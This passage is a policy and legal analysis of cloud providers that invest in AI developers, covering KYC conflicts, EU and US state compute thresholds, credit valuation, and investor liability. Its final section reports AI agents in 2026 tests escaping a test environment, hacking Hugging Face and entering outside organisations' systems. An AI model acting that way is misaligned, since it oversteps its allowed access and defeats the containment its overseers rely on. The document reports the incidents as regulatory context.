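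But the investor has much less reason to send in the report. If Amazon reported Anthropic as high-risk and the government suspended its computing, Amazon could lose money as both shareholder and supplier. The provider also makes most of the judgements in the scheme, including whether a change in use looks suspicious and whether an explanation is good enough, so it can give a developer it has invested in the benefit of the doubt without lying.

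Two of the warning signs work badly when the cloud provider has invested in the developer. One is money from an unclear source, which C can easily rule out because it supplied the money. The other is a request for far more computing than leading models normally need. C invested in L so that L would make such requests, and C's salespeople would welcome one.

A cloud provider with no shares in its customer can still have a conflict of interest. Oracle's contract with OpenAI, for example, is large enough to make Oracle wary of upsetting OpenAI. Equity adds to the conflict by giving the provider a share in the model's success, and the conflict can then outlast the contract. But equity might also make C want to discover problems early, since a scandal at L would reduce the value of C's shares in L as well as C's sales, although C would probably prefer to fix those problems quietly.

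The checks could also harm the developer. L would have to tell C what it was using the machines for, who its key people were and whether it sublet any capacity. L couldn't refuse to provide this information, which would be commercially useful to C if C trains competing models. Any KYC rule for cloud investors would need to restrict who inside the cloud company could see the answers.

Full ownership might remove the check altogether. If C bought all of L, L would no longer be a customer, just as Google's Gemini team isn't a customer in the ordinary sense. Under a rule that covered only customers, a provider could increase its stake in a developer and end up with fewer duties to report on it. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large companies to keep records of their own training too, but they left this for further study and expected that it would need new presidential authority.

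### Who counts as an owner

Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which is an individual who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI but isn't an individual, so the provider would have to look at Microsoft's shareholders. Someone with 10% of Microsoft would indirectly own only about 2.7% of OpenAI, so Microsoft's stake wouldn't make anyone a beneficial owner under this definition.

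If the test counted companies as owners, Microsoft's compliance staff would list their own employer as an owner of OpenAI, an Azure customer. This would at least put the relationship on record, which could be useful to an official who read the file.

The other cloud investors would not be listed on the form. Amazon would have stayed below 25% of Anthropic even if it had converted all its notes at the listing. Cloud C has only 12%, with no votes or other rights that might amount to substantial control. The 25% test is meant to find hidden owners behind shell companies, and it is poorly suited to finding a supplier with a large financial interest, because that interest may consist of notes, credits and a spending commitment.

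Providers also have less help from official registers than Egan and Heim expected. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to report their owners, starting in January 2024, would make it easier to identify the owners of shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule. Banks still have to ask their business customers who owns them.

### How banks deal with their relatives

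Banking law treats a bank's business with an affiliate, a company under the same control as the bank, as inherently risky. Loans to any one affiliate, plus certain other dealings with it, can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, or 20% for all affiliates combined. The affiliate must put up collateral for most loans. The terms must be at least as good for the bank as those it would give an unrelated company.

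These limits were written to protect the bank's depositors from losses elsewhere in the group, not to catch criminals, so the comparison with KYC is loose. But under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report a suspicious transaction by an affiliate as it would anyone else's, and it may not tell the customer about the report. It must also have its compliance programme independently tested.

A cloud version could adopt the rule about strangers fairly easily. C would have to apply the same checks, thresholds and deadlines to L as to a customer of similar size in which it held no shares. C would also have to withhold any report from the executives who manage its stake in L, since some investors have a right to advise the developer's managers and could easily tip them off.

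The definition of an affiliate would need more work. In banking, control generally starts at 25% of any class of voting shares, which would exclude Amazon, Google and Cloud C. For some investments that a banking group holds for resale, the law presumes control from 15% of total equity, including nonvoting shares, and Amazon and Google would fall just short of that too. Any test based on shares will probably miss companies whose main link is a computing contract, so a computing rule might work better if it counted the total value of shares, notes and purchase commitments.

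### Microsoft and G42

One large investment came with more customer checks. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

US officials had worried for some time about G42's links with Chinese companies, including the equipment maker Huawei. They were closely involved in Microsoft's talks with G42, and the New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with both governments. It covered security, export controls, responsible use of AI and checks on the customers who would use the computing. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could enforce G42's promises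 through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to rely on the Emirati courts.

The US government could ask for all this because Microsoft needed export licences to send advanced chips to the Emirates. Amazon needs no such licence to rent Anthropic a data centre in Indiana, so officials have nothing comparable to withhold. Microsoft's stake and board seat may have made its supervision of G42 more effective, but the US government demanded that supervision.

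Little is public about how well G42 has complied. In July 2024, two senior House Republicans were sceptical enough to ask for an intelligence assessment of its ties to China. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had worked hard to meet the security conditions, and that Commerce had approved exports of chips equivalent to another 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. The approval is fairly weak evidence that officials were satisfied, because by then the Trump administration also wanted large AI deals with the Emirates for commercial and diplomatic reasons. Nobody has published an independent audit of the customer checks, and Microsoft, which enforces G42's promises, owns part of the company.

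Compliance elsewhere is just as hard to judge. Reuters found in August 2024 that Chinese state-linked organisations had sought access to advanced chips or AI models through American clouds, often using Chinese intermediaries, so a check on the direct customer can miss the real user. Renting the chips was generally legal at the time, so the finding wasn't evidence that the providers had broken the law. The new export rule also covers indirect access, but its first deadline hasn't passed.

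### Checking the checker

An outside audit would be the most direct remedy. The auditor could compare the provider's bills with its KYC files and check whether the provider had questioned an affiliated developer as closely as other customers. The auditor wouldn't need the model or the training data. Egan and Heim note that American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but a computing rule would cover a few dozen customers at most. An audit costing $10 million a year would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic must spend at Amazon in an average year. The provider would normally choose and pay the auditor, though, so the regulator should at least be able to see the auditor's working papers.

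Developers could also report their training directly to the government, so that officials would not have to rely on the investor to report it. But developers also have reasons to understate a run, so their reports are more useful if officials can compare them with the providers' bills. L and C might both prefer a low figure. The other provider owns no shares in L and has less reason to go along with them, so its records would be the best evidence against a false total.

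The easiest remedy is to require the provider to disclose its stake. C would state in each KYC file that it holds 12% of L, has issued $600 million in credits and expects L to remain a customer. C could prepare this in an afternoon, and the regulator could keep it confidential. The disclosure would help a small government office decide which files to read first, though it wouldn't stop C from ignoring a warning sign. For listed companies such as Amazon and Anthropic, much of this information is already public, so the disclosure would add more for private developers like Moonshot.

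All three remedies depend on officials who can tell when a file is incomplete. Egan and Heim worried that cloud companies would know so much more than a new regulator that they could end up steering it. They suggested outside experts, spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. The rewards might work especially well against a cloud investor, because the investor's engineers who know most about a developer's run usually own far less of the developer than the investor does.

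## Who must report a run above a compute threshold, and how are credits counted?

Some developers have to report large runs to officials themselves, whatever their cloud provider does. The European Union requires developers to give notice when they know that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and to include an estimate of the number of operations. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, but none of those laws requires developers to report the number of operations.

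All four laws measure compute in operations, so a chip-hour paid for with credits counts the same as one paid for with cash. Credits matter when a law's requirements also depend on the run's cost or the developer's revenue.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the developer, not the cloud company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a provider as one that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

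A company does not become the provider by owning shares in a developer or renting it machines. A developer also remains the provider when another company hosts its model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Anthropic therefore remains the provider of Claude when Claude is sold through Amazon's cloud. But Cloud C, the investor in the invented case, would be the provider if it paid Lab L to train a model and then sold that model in Europe under its own brand, even if L's engineers did all the work.

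The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs and set aside the computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. The notice must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

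The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run. One uses chip-hours, as in the estimate for Lab L's run, and the other uses the model's design. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

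On 20,000 H100s, Lab L's run would pass 10^25 operations after about two weeks and end at 10^26. L would know this before it started, and its chip reservation would help prove it. The credits are weaker evidence because L might spend many of them on experiments or on serving customers. At $3 per chip-hour, C's $600 million in credits would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in total.

### Copies and later changes

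The European count is cumulative, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It includes later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the computing used to produce artificial training data. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) must also count the large model's operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

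That rule could apply to a cloud investor. FTC staff found that one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. If C distilled L's model with 10^24 operations of its own, it would have to add L's 10^26, which would put it far over the European threshold. The New York and Illinois laws count the original run and later changes to an earlier model but don't mention distillation, so they probably wouldn't cover C's small model.

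Further training by the developer, or by another company on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The test for whether a change creates a new model applies only to other companies that change the model for themselves, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Such a company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If it can't know or estimate the original figure, a fixed limit applies instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model above the systemic-risk threshold, that limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

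Oddly, this can let an investor use more compute than an outsider to change a model before becoming a provider. C probably knows that L used 10^26 operations, so C could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 on changes. An outsider who couldn't estimate L's total would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^24. At $3 a chip-hour, C could spend about $69 million on changes and the outsider about $7 million.

### Three state laws

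California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It covers a "frontier developer", which the National Law Review describes as any person that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. In the ordinary sense of those words, a cloud company that only supplies machines has done neither. The developer still initiates the run even if an investor makes it possible by releasing the next block of credits.

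New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act covers anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If L planned to pass the threshold, it would therefore be a frontier developer from the first day of its run.

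Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model but omits the words about intention. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. L could argue that the law doesn't apply until its run passes that number, months after the start. This reading is rather weak, because it would give the words about initiating training almost no effect.

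The state laws apply only above 10^26 operations, so they wouldn't cover L's planned run of exactly that size. But New York and Illinois also count toward the total any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Nearly every commercial model goes through some of both before release, so L would soon pass the threshold.

All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

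| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name | Whoever trained the model or initiated its training | The same, including someone who "intends to use" enough computing | Whoever trains the model or initiates its training |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
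| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $500 million, with affiliates | $500 million, with affiliates | $500 million, with affiliates |
| Must the developer report its operation count? | Yes | No | Not by law, though the regulator could ask | Not by law, though the regulator could ask |
| Must it name its owners? | Not in the notice | No | Large developers, above set percentages | Large developers, above set percentages |
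| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |

These laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a developer can't avoid them by renting machines in another state. New York exempts universities doing academic research but California doesn't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A university that trained a very large model on donated cloud credits could therefore have duties in California but not in New York.

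President Biden's October 2023 order told companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and how they protected the parameters. It also told owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The state laws kept the 10^26 threshold but don't require reports from cluster owners. Those reports would have given officials figures from someone other than the developer.

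### What did the run cost?

A threshold measured in operations doesn't depend on price, so it is easy to apply to a run paid for in credits. But the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so a rule meant for a few giant companies gradually reaches smaller ones. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To address this, California has its technology department review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

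Another solution is to add a minimum cost. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The first RAISE bill used the same thresholds, with a lower limit of $5 million for distilled models, according to JD Supra. The bill applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training computation (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). But two developers can pay very different prices for identical training.

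L's run takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. That costs $208 million at $3 an hour, but $97 million at a discounted $1.40, which is just under the limit. The run goes over the limit if the price is above $1.44 an hour.

Credits make the question harder because there are several defensible ways to count them. L pays for 70% of its run with C's credits and the rest in cash.

| How L counts the cost | C's 70% | The other provider's 30% | Total | Over $100 million? |
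|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits at face value, $3 an hour | $146 million | $62 million | $208 million | Yes |
| Credits at what they cost C to honour | $73 million | $62 million | $135 million | Yes |
| Only the cash L paid | $0 | $62 million | $62 million | No |
| Both providers charge a discounted $1.40 | $68 million | $29 million | $97 million | No |

An investor and a developer could use this to avoid the law. C could sell computing to L at $1.40 an hour and take more shares in return, which would move part of the price from the computing contract to the share purchase. L would do the same training on the same machines but fall below the limit.

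SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill dealt with this by using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what the developer paid. If the market price was $3, L's run cost $208 million under all four methods in the table. But large customers' discounts are secret, so an average market price is partly guesswork. The developer also made the estimate, which had to be reasonable.

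Valuing compute at market prices doesn't solve the problem of progress in chips and software, and isn't entirely meant to. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a run that used 8-bit numbers throughout would need half as many chip-hours. At $3 an hour it would cost $104 million, although the law would count the same 10^26 operations. The American export rule, by contrast, gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. If the price fell by 15 cents an hour, the law would no longer cover the run. Someone who wants to regulate only the richest developers might like that result, but it is much harder to defend if the concern is what the model can do.

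New York dropped the cost test from the final RAISE Act and adopted California's scope, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This removed the arguments about the price of a credit. The revenue test that replaced the cost test treats credits unusually.

### One run on two clouds

With L's run split 70/30 between two clouds, only L knows the total compute, and neither provider could tell from its own records that the model had reached 10^26. L keeps its duties despite the split, because under the state laws all of a model's training counts, wherever it happens.

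Both cloud providers have performed more than 10^25 operations, the threshold under European law, so each could tell by itself that L had probably passed it. L would have to spread the run over at least ten providers to keep each at or below 10^25, which would be slow and awkward. But if L's run used only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, split 70/30 between the two providers, neither could tell by itself that L had passed the threshold.

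Even a cloud provider that hosts the whole run would have trouble telling whether a run near the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded it. The provider knows how many chip-hours it billed but has to estimate how efficiently L used the chips. At 30% of peak speed, 69 million chip-hours give 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% they give 1.25 × 10^26. L can calculate the figure more precisely from the model's size and the amount of training data, which the provider usually doesn't know.

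Putting the duty on the developer therefore makes sense, but officials also need a way to check its compute count. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so C couldn't audit L. But the rule doesn't mention the developer's investors, so an auditor that earned large fees from C could apparently audit L. A more basic weakness is that a developer hires an auditor only after accepting that the law covers it, so a developer that wrongly put its run below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, wouldn't hire an auditor who could find the mistake.

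Two companies could also divide the training between them. Suppose L trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands it to C, which trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used that many itself. New York's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", so the split seems to keep both companies outside it. Two other parts of the law probably prevent that. The count for a modified model includes the original run, and a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". A cloud investor and its developer would fit that phrase better than most pairs of companies, at least if they had planned the handover together.

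The European rules would apply more directly to both L and C. L's part is already above 10^25 floating-point operations. C's part is more than a third of L's, so C would become the provider of the modified model if it did the work for itself.

### Whose revenue counts?

The state laws add an affiliate's revenue to the developer's. They define an affiliate in nearly identical terms, as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". California's version is in the code section that CounselStack reproduces. The New York and Illinois texts don't define control or set a percentage of shares that would establish it.

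American financial rules often define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. If courts use that meaning here, Alphabet is an affiliate of Google DeepMind, which it owns, and Alphabet's revenue counts. Amazon probably isn't an affiliate of Anthropic, because it can't direct Anthropic's policies.

Whether C is an affiliate makes no difference for Anthropic, which passed $500 million in revenue long ago, but it could matter a lot for L. Suppose L had $80 million in revenue last year and C had $100 billion. If C is an affiliate, L is a large frontier developer and must publish a risk plan. Otherwise L has only the lighter duties, even though it trained a model that cost $208 million at list price.

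C's 12% of nonvoting stock is almost certainly not enough for control, and a larger nonvoting stake might not be either. In principle, C could own 60% of L's value and be entitled to most of its profit without having a vote. If L's founders made every decision, none of C's revenue would count.

Contracts could change the result, because control doesn't have to come from shares. A right to approve L's budget and appoint its chief executive would be good evidence of control, even if C owned no stock. An exclusive computing contract would be weaker evidence. The British authority decided that even Microsoft's strong influence over OpenAI did not amount to control. American judges wouldn't have to follow that decision, but it suggests that the affiliate test won't cover most cloud investors.

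OpenAI's own history shows how the test could leave out an important developer. With a revenue goal of only $100 million in 2022, it would have been well below the $500 million limit unless Microsoft's revenue counted too. (OpenAI's models of that period were also below 10^26 operations, so today's laws would have missed them anyway.)

Credits widen this gap because the whole $600 million can eventually count towards C's revenue while adding nothing to L's. A developer that relies on an investor's computing can stay below the limit for years.

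California's legislature made this more likely when it narrowed the bill. Lawmakers raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Their motive was reasonable, since a small company may struggle to pay for compliance staff, but that argument is much less convincing for a company with a billion dollars from a cloud investor.

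The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If L released its model in January 2027 and sold $700 million of access by December, it would become a large developer only in 2028. The model could have many users for most of its first year on the market without the risk plan that the law requires of large developers.

### The owners on New York's form

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The form must include some of the developer's owners, under a rule in the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) that depends on whether the company is publicly traded. Registration is therefore not a simple way to see who pays for a developer's computing.

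A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own at least 50%. Anthropic listed in November, so it doesn't have to name Amazon, with 14.6%, or Google, with 13.4%, as it would have if it had stayed private.

Because OpenAI is still private, it would have to name Microsoft on the current form. If OpenAI lists its shares, the next form could omit Microsoft. Amazon may not be on the current form, because the first $15 billion of its promised investment bought less than 2% of OpenAI.

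The rule is probably lighter for public companies because securities filings already disclose their large shareholders. Relying on those filings works poorly for cloud investors with nonvoting shares, such as Amazon and Google, because the usual table of large shareholders leaves them out.

If L were large enough to register, it would probably have to name C. The law refers to a 5% "interest", which isn't limited to voting shares. It is less clear whether a convertible note counts before it turns into stock. Credits and spending commitments aren't ownership, so the requirement doesn't cover them. New York's regulator can ask for more information than the law lists, and a question about the developer's three largest suppliers of computing would take very little effort to answer.

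Illinois uses the same percentages but requires a new statement every year, compared with every two years in New York. Both states also require an update after a material change.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy writer Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers focus on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. One trigger they suggested was a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. A company above it would have duties covering all its relevant work, while a start-up or university below it would have none, even if it trained one unusually large model.

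They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers can now improve a model's answers by using more compute when it responds, which doesn't count toward a training threshold. Better methods also let them train equally capable models with fewer operations. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but considers a threshold the most suitable approach at present.

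They also argue that some risks depend on how the whole company behaves. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or fail to protect its parameters and research secrets from thieves. A law that applies only once a single model passes a threshold may deal with these risks badly. This seems right for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which train many models and use them internally long before customers do.

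In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and an outsider can partly check the figure afterwards. Neither is true of a model's abilities, which nobody knows for certain until the model exists. Heim and Koessler didn't think compute alone should determine what a developer had to do. The AI Act works somewhat like this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is below the threshold.

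A rule for big companies could also miss a small company with a dangerous model. A separate Illinois bill, HB 4705, included a finding that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that any threshold misses something, and that the largest developers will usually reach new abilities first. That gives lawmakers some time to react, but not necessarily much.

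L's run passes the European compute threshold and, after a little fine-tuning, the American ones. But L records only $208 million of research expense for the run, so a $1 billion trigger would not cover it unless L spends about $800 million more on research that year.

A spending trigger handles credits better than the states' revenue test, because L's research expense includes the computing it paid for with credits. That expense still depends on how L and C valued the credits, so a lawmaker would be wise to use SB 1047's market-price rule.

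Whether companies count as affiliates matters more under company-based rules, however. Suppose C funded five small developers, each with $300 million of research spending. Together they would spend $1.5 billion, mostly on C's machines, but none would reach the trigger unless the law combined their spending. If C held only nonvoting stock in each, the usual definition of an affiliate wouldn't combine them. A compute threshold would at least cover any of the five that trained a large enough model.

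The American states already combine the two approaches, using a compute threshold to select developers and a revenue test to select the large ones. The revenue test fits cloud investors worst. A state could replace it with a test based on the market value of all the computing a developer used in a year, however the developer paid for it. At a limit of $100 million, L would have the heavier duties because of its own run, and nobody would have to decide whether C controlled it. Officials could check L's figure for C's cloud quite easily, because C has to deduct every chip-hour from L's credit balance and both companies have a copy of the account.

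## Who answers for harm from a model trained on an investor's computers?

The reporting laws don't cover Cloud C, but people hurt by Lab L's model could sue C for damages under ordinary civil law. C might be liable as an owner of L, as its supplier, as a company that knowingly helped L do wrong, or as a seller of the finished model. It faces the most legal risk as a seller and the least as an owner. Courts have decided very few cases like this, so lawyers have to argue from older ones about pollution, social media and ordinary goods.

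Suppose criminals use L's model to shut down hospital computers, injuring patients and causing $2 billion in damage. After paying the other cloud provider for its part of the run, L has about $338 million of C's cash left. The victims' lawyers would soon consider suing C, because it can pay.

### C as an owner

Shareholders normally risk only what they invested. If L went bankrupt, C's 12% stake would become worthless, but the victims couldn't collect the rest of the $2 billion from C. American courts rarely set this protection aside, and when they do, it is usually because an owner has dominated a company and misused it, for instance by draining its assets or giving it far too little money for the risks it takes. C doesn't dominate L, but the credits raise the question of whether L has enough money for its risks, because it can't compensate victims with $600 million of computing.

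An owner is also liable for what it does itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent company doesn't have to pay for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. It may have to pay if it ran the part of the plant's operations that caused the pollution. The Court was applying an environmental statute, so the case is only an analogy, but it suggests that C would be more at risk of liability if its engineers told L which safety tests to skip than if it doubled its stake.

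### C as a supplier

To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that C owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the damage. The supplier of a general-purpose service seldom owes such a duty for what a customer makes with it, particularly when a criminal does the harm on purpose. But if thieves copied L's model from C's badly guarded machines and then used it to attack the hospitals, the victims could base their claim on C's own security failures rather than on L's training.

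Product liability requires a defective product but not carelessness. American courts generally hold a component's maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this caused the product's defect. This rule is hard to apply to rented computing, because it is a service and none of C's chips end up in L's model.

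In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Google had rented chips to Character.AI, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia pursue claims against Google both as a component maker and for assisting Character.AI. The ruling gives cloud investors some reason to worry, but Garcia had also alleged that Google's own language-model technology went into the product, which goes well beyond renting out chips. The judge had to assume that her allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury could test them.

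### C as a helper

A company can be liable for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong if it actually knew about the wrong and gave substantial assistance. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting the group's material. The companies knew the group used their services but had treated it much like any other user, and the court unanimously rejected the claim.

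C treats L very differently from other users, since it chose L, funded it and set aside thousands of chips for it. To be liable, C would still have to know about a particular wrong. Training a powerful model is legal, and a vague worry that someone might misuse it wouldn't be enough.

*Musk v. OpenAI* came close to testing this ground against a cloud investor, Microsoft. Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations by building a business on top of the nonprofit. He accused Microsoft of aiding the betrayal by investing $13 billion from 2019 to 2023, the Miami Herald reported. Microsoft had also agreed in 2019 to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. The alleged assistance therefore consisted of money and computers, which investors usually provide in a compute-for-equity deal.

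In early 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed evidence of what Microsoft knew about OpenAI, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. A 2016 Microsoft slide deck described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no need to make a financial return, and listed Musk as a co-chair. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives include the words "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI, and a wish not "to get caught up in something".

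Microsoft had a decent answer. OpenAI had promised in each investment contract that the deal wouldn't breach an obligation to anyone else, and its application for tax-exempt status didn't disclose any agreement with Musk. Scott's email is also better evidence of suspicion than of knowledge. He asked whether the donors knew about a plan, and may not have known whether they had a legal right to stop it. The 2020 notes are harder to dismiss, though they are short and are someone else's summary.

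The judge thought a jury should decide. She found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She had to read the evidence in Musk's favour at that stage, so she was not ruling that Microsoft knew. She dismissed two other claims against Microsoft, for interfering with a contract and for unjust enrichment. The enrichment claim failed because Musk had no contract-like relationship with Microsoft. Most victims of a harmful model would also lack such a relationship with a company that merely profited from it.

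The jury did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI, because on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge upheld it (The Decoder, 2026), and the claim against Microsoft failed as well (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He would have to win on the time limits before anyone considered Microsoft's conduct again.

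So the case doesn't settle whether cloud investors are liable. It also concerned a broken promise to donors, which Microsoft's executives could have worked out from documents they already had. A victim of L's model would instead need to show that C knew of something wrong in the training or release, perhaps that L had skipped a safety test the law required. A close partnership increases the investor's risk, because emails from engineers who work inside the developer's teams could show what the investor knew.

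### C as a seller

Suppose C also sells L's model through its own cloud, bills the customers and answers their support calls. In much of the United States, a victim can sue any commercial seller of a defective product, even if the seller was careful and played no part in making it. The victim then doesn't need to show who designed the training or what C knew about it.

Several things could still defeat the claim. Courts haven't settled whether a model used over the internet is a product, although the judge in the Florida case was willing to treat Character.AI's app as one for claims about its design. Hospitals that only lost income would also have a weaker claim than injured patients. C sold access only to its own customers, so it would not have been the seller if the criminals had used L's website.

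That last point matters less when a developer does much of its business through cloud providers, as Anthropic does. A claimant's lawyer might also cite the developer's accounts. OpenAI has treated Microsoft as the main seller on Azure in its accounts, which wouldn't bind a court but wouldn't help Microsoft.

Many states protect a seller that didn't make the product, as long as the victim can sue the maker instead. The protection often lapses if the maker is bankrupt, and in the hospital case L soon would be. C would therefore become a more attractive defendant just as its shares in L became worthless.

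The EU's new Product Liability Directive will broaden this ground. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the company that imported the product. A distributor may have to pay if it can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month. A cloud investor that sells an American developer's model to Europeans could count as an importer or a distributor, and one that sells the model under its own brand would count as the manufacturer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospitals would have to rely on other law.

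### Whom the authorities have pursued

Public authorities have so far pursued developers. The European Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

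Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Amazon would owe the Commission nothing, but would bear roughly $300 million of the loss through its 14.6% stake. There may be no fine, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

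The reported requests went to the two developers, not to the companies that rent them machines. That follows from the Act, which puts its duties on developers. A cloud company might still have useful evidence, since an agent that breaks out of a rented machine leaves traces in the network traffic.

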